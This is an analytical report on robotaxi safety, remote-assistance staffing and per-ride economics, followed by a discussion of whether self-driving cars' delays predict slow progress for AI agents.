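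### How far the record carries over

Driverless systems differ widely in safety, so Waymo's record can't be generalized to other developers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often, though both companies had permission to run cars without drivers on the same streets. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person.

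Even Waymo's record is limited evidence about general autonomy, because it covers only the places and conditions where the company chose to drive. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the five areas it covers have little snow. The cars could also stop or request help from remote staff in uncertain situations.

The safety record disproves the claim that today's software is too unreliable to match human drivers anywhere. It also weakens the argument that rare situations must make robotaxis more dangerous than human drivers overall. Over 271 million miles, the cars met many unusual situations and either handled them or failed in ways that seldom hurt anyone.

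A company could test its cars in new conditions fairly quickly by comparing injury rates. If both Waymo and people kept their current injury rates in snow, about 1.7 million miles of snowy driving would probably show that Waymo was safer. A hundred cars driving 170 miles a day would cover that in 100 days. Denver doesn't have 100 days of snowy roads in a winter, and Waymo had only dozens of cars there in September, so the test would take several winters or a larger fleet. Researchers would also need to know how many miles people drive in snow, which Waymo's current benchmark doesn't include.

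## How much human help the cars still need, and whether the service can pay

A robotaxi has no driver, but people still assist it remotely, charge it, clean it and retrieve it when it gets stuck. Skeptics say that companies have shifted the driver's work to other workers instead of eliminating it. If so, driverless taxis could be safe and still never make money, because the company would pay for the sensors and computers on top of the labor.

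### Advice, remote driving and rescue

Some kinds of human help matter more than others. Remote advice usually takes seconds and leaves the car driving itself, while a remote driver takes over the steering and braking. If neither can free the car, somebody has to go to it and drive or tow it away, which takes much longer and can leave a street blocked.

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies which of these they use. His office published several of the replies along with Interiano's letter for Aurora.

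| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice only |
| May Mobility | Suggest maneuvers, or approve ones the car proposes |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured answers |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Give advice; a US team can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which by February it had done only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car forward or back, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph |

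Tesla is the exception. It says that remote driving avoids the wait for a field worker to recover the car, and at 10 mph that is a reasonable trade for the risk. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 13 feet in that time at 30 mph, but only about 4 feet at 10 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is.

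Markey's office was also concerned that about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, with Philippine driver's licenses and a typical one-way communication delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for US staff. The delay matters little for advice, because the car still does the braking and swerving. Knowledge of US roads could matter more, although the best-known piece of wrong advice, which sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus, came from a remote worker in Michigan.

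All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, although California's regulator publishes a version of it.

### From Cruise's 1.5 workers to Waymo's 70 agents

The claim that driverless cars still have human drivers, only working remotely, became popular in late 2023, when *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus wrote that no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators anywhere near that often.

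Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, largely confirmed the frequency but disputed what it meant. According to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, he said the figure counted sessions started by the car, many of which the car resolved before a person looked. Gizmodo also carried his reply, in which he said the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

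If Vogt was right, one fully occupied assistant could have served 25 to 50 cars, so nearly all of the 1.5 workers per car must have been doing other jobs. Those other workers were the main threat to profit. At $60,000 a year each, they would have cost about $12 a ride, even if every Cruise car had given 21 rides a day, as Waymo's do in California. Remote help for 3% of the time, at $30 an hour, would have cost under a dollar for each hour a car was on the road. Marcus was right that Cruise could not make a profit with that staffing, but wrong to blame the remote assistants. A larger fleet would have spread some of the other jobs over more cars, lowering their cost per car.

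Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes around 300 to 350 employees, so the ratio of employed agents to cars is closer to one for every nine or ten. Both ratios are far below one driver per car, but they leave out cleaners, mechanics and depot staff. Waymo says these workers number in the hundreds in the cities it serves, but it does not report figures for each city.

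### A flat rate in California

California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard analyzed, show 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or one every 206 miles and about 4 for every 100 rides. This rate may not be comparable with Cruise's, which looks 40 or 50 times higher, because Cruise counted every session a car opened, while California seems to count only stops. Waymo's cars also request help when they could proceed without it, and Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers.

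Stops alone would not keep 70 agents busy. If the California rate had applied to the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour, each lasting seconds or minutes. The rest of their time presumably goes to requests from moving cars, checks on whether a car is clean or empty, and waiting. The San Francisco power cut showed that some slack is necessary. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer robotaxis on the road if they can't keep up.

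The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, although Waymo had told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time and that it expected further reductions. One flat quarter doesn't refute that, because the rate may have fallen in some areas and been higher in others. For example, if the rate on familiar streets fell from 4.9 to 4.5 stops per 1,000 miles, but was 8 in newly added territory that accounted for 11% of the miles, the average would still be 4.9. California's data don't separate familiar streets from new territory.

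Because the rate is flat, the need for help grows, for now, with the miles driven. The cars drove 18% more miles than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, so stops rose from about 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides. If Waymo reached its planned 20,000 cars with February's ratio of agents to cars, it would need about 470 agents on duty. Whether it could afford them depends on the other costs of a ride.

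### What one ride costs

No company publishes its cost per ride, so the estimate below relies on assumptions. It uses California's averages for the third quarter, when a Waymo car gave about 21 rides a day. The average ride involved 4.25 miles with a passenger and 3.9 miles without one. The remote staff cost is based on Waymo's 70 agents and four million weekly miles. It assumes pay and overheads of $30 an hour, which is probably too high for agents in the Philippines.

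| Cost | Assumption | Per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $70,000 over five years, plus a 10% yearly return on half the price | $2.28 |
| Cleaning, plugging in and inspection | One hour of work a day at $30 | $1.43 |
| Depot and chargers | $25 a day | $1.19 |
| Electricity | 10 cents a mile | $0.82 |
| Repairs and tires | 10 cents a mile | $0.82 |
| Remote staff | 9 cents a mile | $0.72 |
| Insurance | $15 a day | $0.71 |
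| Total | | $7.97 |

Remote staff are among the smallest costs. They would add less than a dollar a ride even if the number needed per mile never fell. A human driver who earned $20 an hour and gave two rides an hour would cost $10 a ride. The service still has to do some of the driver's work, since a driver who owns a car also cleans, charges and parks it. But cleaning and remote help together cost $2.15 a ride, so on these assumptions most of the labor cost has gone.

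Revenue is just as uncertain. In *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund puts Waymo's yearly revenue at $355 million as of February 2026. That is about $17 a ride, based on the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported that month. But Asplund also says Waymo charges $5.70 per kilometer, which would make a typical California ride cost $39, so at least one of his figures must be wrong.

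At $17 a ride, Waymo would keep about $9 after these costs, or 53%. Asplund estimates roughly 60%. The ride would lose money only if everything except the car cost more than 2.6 times the assumed amount. The table omits customer service, card fees, airport charges and all engineering.

### Cheaper cars or busier ones

The next table changes the price of the car and the number of rides but keeps the other assumptions the same. Asplund says Waymo's cars are in use 35% of the time and that the company is aiming for 55% or more, which would raise the number of rides from 21 a day to 33.

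| Car | Price | Source of the price | 10 rides a day | 21 rides | 33 rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | $175,000 | Sacra's estimate | $21.34 | $11.39 | $8.10 |
| Newer Waymo | $70,000 | International Energy Agency estimate | $14.14 | $7.97 | $5.92 |
| Waymo's possible Hyundai | $50,000 | Company target, according to Sacra | $12.78 | $7.31 | $5.51 |
| Tesla Cybercab or Baidu RT6 | $30,000 | Tesla's target; Sacra's estimate for Baidu | $11.41 | $6.66 | $5.09 |

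For a $175,000 Jaguar, price matters more than the number of rides a day. Replacing it with a $50,000 car saves $4.08 a ride at 21 rides a day, while keeping it and reaching 33 rides saves $3.29. A $70,000 car already provides most of the saving from a cheaper car. Halving its price saves another $1.14 a ride, while doubling its rides saves $2.81. If cars wear out after a fixed distance, about 310,000 miles on these assumptions, instead of a fixed time, doubling the rides saves about $1.90, which is still more than halving the price.

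A company can cut costs by buying cheaper cars, but it has less control over how many people ride. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second, and miles with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that some cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that the partial return to freeways may have spread the cars out inefficiently.

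The 3.9 empty miles cost only about $1.10 a ride in electricity, wear and remote help. They are a bigger problem if they result from too few passengers, because adding cars would then push the number of rides per car down toward the table's figure of 10 a day. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because people travel into a city center in the morning and out of it in the evening, and a fleet large enough for Friday night will have more cars than it needs at dawn on Tuesday.

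### Tesla's cheaper car

Tesla's Cybercab would be the cheapest American robotaxi if it meets the target sale price of under $30,000 that Musk announced in 2024. Each car could cost more than that to build, especially while production is slow.

So far Tesla's cars don't seem to be busy. In September and October 2026 its fleet drove roughly 80 unsupervised miles a day for each car registered in Texas, less than half of what Waymo's cars drive in California, although some registered cars may not have been in service. If Tesla's rides are as long as Waymo's, 80 miles is about 10 rides. A $30,000 car giving 10 rides a day costs more per ride than a $70,000 car giving 21.

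Tesla also charges less. Asplund puts its price at about $2 per kilometer, or $14 for a typical California ride, which would cover the $11.41 cost in the table. But the same set of prices overstated Waymo's revenue per ride by more than half. If the prices are too high but the ratio between the two companies is right, Tesla takes in about $6 a ride and loses money even at 21 rides a day. A company with Tesla's cash might reasonably accept those losses for a few years to win passengers.

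### Profit per vehicle in China

Chinese companies make stronger claims than Waymo or Tesla, saying that their cars already pay for themselves in some cities. Pony.ai claims a profit per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide claims the same in Guangzhou. Baidu said in 2025 that its robotaxis in Wuhan had broken even by a similar measure.

Pony.ai has explained its calculation best. According to 刘's *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the two listed companies' results, it covers depreciation (about half the total), electricity, remote and ground staff, cleaning and maintenance, insurance, parking and communications. These are nearly the same costs as in the estimate above, so the claim is meaningful. However, the calculation leaves out research at headquarters, the cost of starting up in new cities and expansion abroad, as 潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026),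 an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, points out.

Some of the savings are measurable. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, reports that insurance for its newest robotaxis fell 19% per car on renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver. The lower premium also supports the company's safety record, since an insurer has no reason to understate the cars' risk.

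At Chinese fares, a robotaxi can make a profit only if its costs are low. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue was about $18 million in the quarter. Even if passengers had paid all of it, each of its 2,768 cars would have earned only about $70 a day. In the American estimate, the depot, cleaning and insurance alone cost that much. Profit per vehicle in Guangzhou therefore depends on Chinese wages and rents as well as the technology, so a company could not simply reproduce it in Los Angeles, where fares are also much higher.

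WeRide's claim covers a small business. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) says that its cars in China averaged 21 rides a day, about the same as Waymo's in California, with a peak of 33. The company's robotaxi revenue was just over 100 million yuan for the quarter, and more than 90% of it came from abroad, which leaves about 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) for China. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) notes that the company gave no profit or loss figures per car.

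Abroad, local partners buy WeRide's cars and run the fleets, and WeRide takes a share of the revenue for about six years. Its chief financial officer says both sides already make a profit. That is easy to believe of WeRide, since it earns money when it delivers a car. The partners' accounts, and whether they order more cars, will show whether the rides are profitable. Pony.ai uses a similar arrangement abroad, and it doesn't separate fares from car deliveries to partners when it reports robotaxi revenue.

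### Losses at the company level

Every one of these businesses still loses money once research and expansion count.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating or adjusted loss | Includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's Other Bets | $372 million | $2.05 billion | Waymo and several unrelated businesses |
| Pony.ai | $44.6 million | $68.7 million | Robotaxis, trucks and other products |
| WeRide | $48 million | About $50 million | Robotaxis, driver assistance and data services |

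Pony.ai's gross profit covered about a tenth of its operating expenses. 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026) reports that Pony.ai paid out $78 million more cash than it took in over the quarter, and that its US shares had lost about three quarters of their value since the end of 2025. WeRide's adjusted loss grew by 22% in a year. The company says its cash will last more than four years, but its cash and short-term investments fell by 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that pace they would last about 17 months. WeRide's filing doesn't give operating cash flow, so the fall may include spending that won't recur.

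Alphabet's segment lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter of 2025, Hong reports, so its loss has grown by 43% while its revenue has grown by 8%. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss or the revenue comes from Waymo. Waymo gave about 1.4 million more rides in California than a year earlier, which would have brought in about $24 million at $17 each. The whole segment's revenue rose by only about $28 million, although Waymo had also added many cities, so either passengers are paying less than $17 or another business in the segment shrank.

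Asplund estimates that Waymo spends at least $5 billion a year more than it takes in. To cover that at a margin of $9 a ride, it would need about 72,000 cars providing about 10.6 million rides a week, around 20 times as many rides as in August 2026. At the same margin, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would earn about $1.4 billion a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the $5 billion presumably includes buying cars, which is already counted in the cost per ride. But the margin would shrink if competition with Tesla pushed fares down.

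These losses can occur even when the rides are profitable, because a company that spends billions on engineers and on expanding to new cities will lose money for years. Ford's managers worried in 2022 that nobody had a profitable business model at scale. Four years later, still no company has one, though a busy car in a city with high fares probably makes money.

### Accounts for one city

An audited profit and loss account for a city that has had robotaxis for years, such as San Francisco, Phoenix or Guangzhou, would largely show whether the service can pay. It would have to include depots, local staff and a share of remote staff, spread the cost of each car over its actual working life, and list software development separately. How long the cars last may matter most. If they last three years instead of five, each ride costs $1.22 more in a $70,000 car and about $3 more in a Jaguar.

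Waymo could publish such an account now, though it has little reason to show competitors its costs. If it went public, it would at least have to report its revenue and losses separately from Alphabet's other businesses. Pony.ai and WeRide publish audited annual accounts, but not for individual cities.

Staff per car would be easier to publish and nearly as useful. In February 2026 Waymo had one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. If it has 20,000 cars and 200 agents on duty at the end of 2027, each agent will cover 100 cars, and the skeptics' claim will be very hard to defend. If it has 470 agents on duty, the cars will need as much help as before. The count should include cleaners, mechanics and the people who fetch stranded cars, since they cost more than the remote staff and better driving software will not replace most of them.

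## What the missed dates are taken to show about forecasts of AI

Many people expect forecasts of AI that can do most office work to be wrong, as forecasts of driverless cars were. They point out that self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations for years before anyone could rely on them. Today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel, are also impressive in demonstrations. They conclude that agents will need many more years of work before they can replace a person, whatever their developers say.

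### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving AI from 2017 to 2022 after working at OpenAI, is well placed to make this argument. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He said nobody would yet hire an agent in place of an employee because agents "just don't work." He admitted that ten years was an intuition, based on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

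Much of that intuition came from driving, where Karpathy thinks each extra nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. Patel raised the usual objection that software can tolerate more mistakes than a car. Karpathy thinks a catastrophic coding mistake is easy to make, and agents can produce code very quickly. If a careful programmer breaks an important system once in seven years, a thousand agents with the same error rate and pace would break one about every two and a half days. An employer might accept those failures in exchange for a thousand programmers' work, but it could not ignore them.

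Karpathy also expects obstacles that have little to do with the software. People have put traffic cones on Waymo's cars, and he thinks other kinds of AI will face similar interference, along with legal and insurance disputes. He suspects that many of the shortest AI timelines come from the need to raise money, which also influenced the dates given for driverless cars.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

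In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods are invented, turned into products and adopted at different speeds. They use driving to show how far apart these stages can be. They also distinguish what a system can do from how reliably it does it.

| Stage | Meaning | When driving reached it |
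|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can do the task | 2010: Google's cars completed ten 100-mile routes |
| Reliability | It does the task well enough that nobody has to supervise | 2020: Waymo opened a driverless service in some Phoenix suburbs |
| Deployment | Many people use it | Not yet: Waymo gave about 0.5% of US ride-hailing trips in August 2026 |

The last figure uses a rough estimate of 100 million US ride-hailing trips a week.

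Tests of AI mostly measure capability. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In a paper written with others, he and Kapoor suggest measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). For example, two agents might each complete 90% of their tasks. If one always fails at the same kind of task, its user can learn not to give it those tasks, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does.

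Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the gap took so long to close for cars because developers had to expand testing gradually for safety. Each improvement in the software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, while driving took more than two decades. They predict similarly slow progress on other important tasks that are hard to simulate and in which mistakes have serious consequences.

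In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan says it would count against this prediction if AI learned from games and then did well at open-ended work, or if there were truly convincing simulations of that work. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built a shopping agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

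In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. Faster progress in the laboratory, including any single breakthrough, would therefore not refute their thesis, so only evidence from real workplaces can test it.

### Why software may not follow the same path

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people read too much into the one example of self-driving cars. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he points out that driving is an unusual job even for people, because most minutes are easy and what matters most is not making a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. Programmers, by contrast, can test their code and think it over before anyone uses it.

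Checking and retrying can make up for a great deal of unreliability. If an agent solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a perfect test rejects every wrong answer, its chance of succeeding within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that is right half the time and can retry after a failure would succeed within ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time, but a car that hits someone while turning left can't undo the harm by trying again.

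If the test wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about 1% of the answers this agent delivers will be wrong, however many attempts it gets. Retrying therefore makes reliability depend less on the agent and more on whatever checks its work.

Mathematical proofs come closest to having a perfect test. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A failed proof uses time and computing power but doesn't hurt anyone.

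Programming moved faster than Karpathy had expected. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." The change came only two months after the interview. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) calls this a dramatic reversal, though he had always used agents daily and his ten-year estimate was for something close to a full employee. His change of mind is still strong evidence against using driving to predict when agents will become useful for programming, but weaker evidence about when they will be able to work without anyone checking.

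Wiblin reviewed the evidence of faster AI progress in 2026 and found it less decisive than it first looks, and says models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, AI's performance in mathematics and tested code is a poor guide to how it will perform in other office work, and its performance in driving may be too.

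### Learning speed, cheap copies and bold users

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance very fast, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn. AI that learned from as little data as people do could avoid the long loop. This is a fair objection to treating the loop as a fixed limit, but a teenager starts with 16 years of experience of the physical world, and the argument doesn't show when AI will learn as efficiently.

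Patel suggested to Karpathy that today's models already have much of that background. He said early self-driving teams had to build basic perception from scratch, while adapting a language model to a new job might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalize that well. Even if Patel is right, Waymo still takes about a year to expand to a new city.

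Karpathy did accept Patel's point that serving one more user of an AI model costs far less than building another car, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He also roughly agreed that a car has to react so quickly that its network must be small, a limit that matters less for office work. Tesla's trouble with its HW3 computers shows how tight that limit can be.

The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan remains responsible for the patient, much as a Tesla owner remains responsible for the car when using driver assistance, which also spread quickly. A commenter on Christiano's post predicted in 2023 that AI would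 likewise spread as an assistant well before it could replace people in their jobs.

The boldest users of AI could still have a large effect. The AI Futures Project expects the largest effects to begin inside AI companies, which can use their own models for research without a permit. The history of self-driving cars offers little guidance on this, because no carmaker could use its cars to design better ones.

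### What made driving slow, applied to two other tasks

Whether the comparison holds depends on the task. The table compares driving with fixing a bug in well-tested software and with predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records.

| | Driving a taxi | Fixing a bug | Predicting sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Can kill within seconds | Usually another attempt | A missed case can be fatal |
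| Rarity of serious failures | Very rare, so safety takes millions of miles to show | Tests reveal many at once | Common in a poor tool, rare in a good one |
| Physical deployment | Cars, depots and chargers | None | Almost none |
| Public permission | Permits and public tolerance | The company decides | Hospitals, doctors and sometimes regulators |
| Checking before harm occurs | Only with a driver watching | Easy | Possible, but false alarms waste doctors' time |

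On every row, fixing a bug looks easier to automate than driving. This would change if the software controlled a hospital's ventilators. One missed bug could then kill people, so its developers would have to test it much more like a car.

Using AI to predict sepsis has gone badly, even though it needs no vehicles. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the medical software company Epic that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project agrees that there was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis when it wrote its reply. Epic could copy its software at little cost, but that didn't help because the tool didn't work.

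The difficulty of checking the work may be the most important of these features. Tesla has well over a million subscriptions to its supervised driving software, but Texas had fewer than 2,000 Tesla robotaxis registered in early December 2026. Both products operate on public roads, where an error can kill someone, and the main difference is that the supervised software has a person watching the road. Removing that person has taken much longer than selling the assistance, so other jobs may also be slow to automate fully wherever nobody can easily check the work.

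The need for public permission explains only part of the delay in self-driving cars, because companies weren't ready even where the law allowed driverless cars. It may matter more now that the technology works. Kapoor and colleagues describe continuing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans," and Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that strong safety data hasn't increased public trust. A hospital AI tool could face the same distrust even after it became better than a doctor.

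### Errors in both directions

Christiano's bets are useful because they put numbers on a forecast by someone who wasn't selling cars. In 2016 he gave a 60% chance that people in ten US cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. He bet on it at even odds about a dozen times and lost. But he recalls that nearly everyone he asked thought even 50% was too high, and that three people who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy. If his experience was typical, people working on the cars forecast more accurately than the executives did, and the missed dates are a better reason to distrust chief executives' AI forecasts than to distrust everyone's.

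Researchers' views also differ between the two fields. In 2023, Christiano gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be able to do the work of any human expert cheaply. The AI researchers he most respected tended to think that was too low, whereas the self-driving engineers had thought his odds for self-driving cars were too high. This is weak evidence, because he chose whom to respect, but it suggests that the comparison with driving shouldn't be applied automatically to AI.

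After losing, Christiano forecast that it would take about two and a half more years to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities. That pointed to early 2026, and Waymo passed ten cities that year, so he was right to within several months. His original seven-year forecast took about ten years to come true. Stretching a five-year AI forecast by the same proportion would make it about seven years. But Musk's two-year forecast of December 2015 still has not come true after eleven years, so the right correction depends heavily on whose forecast it is.

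Some skeptics were just as wrong. In December 2023, Naked Capitalism's *Self-Driving Cars Hit the Wall* quoted the transport writer Christian Wolmar, who called driverless cars AI's greatest test and said it had "failed miserably." Six months later, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. Anyone who concluded from the missed dates that driverless services were decades away was more wrong than Christiano.

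Optimists have since overestimated how fast Waymo's service would grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called driving "an exponential that hasn't hit you yet" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every six months, and he cited a projection of perhaps 1.5 million a week by the end of 2026. The next doubling, to 500,000, took about 16 months.

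Mowshowitz's better point about Karpathy's ten-year forecast is that even if the comparison with driving is sound and AI that can do most people's jobs is a decade away, "10 years is still not that much time" for a society to prepare.
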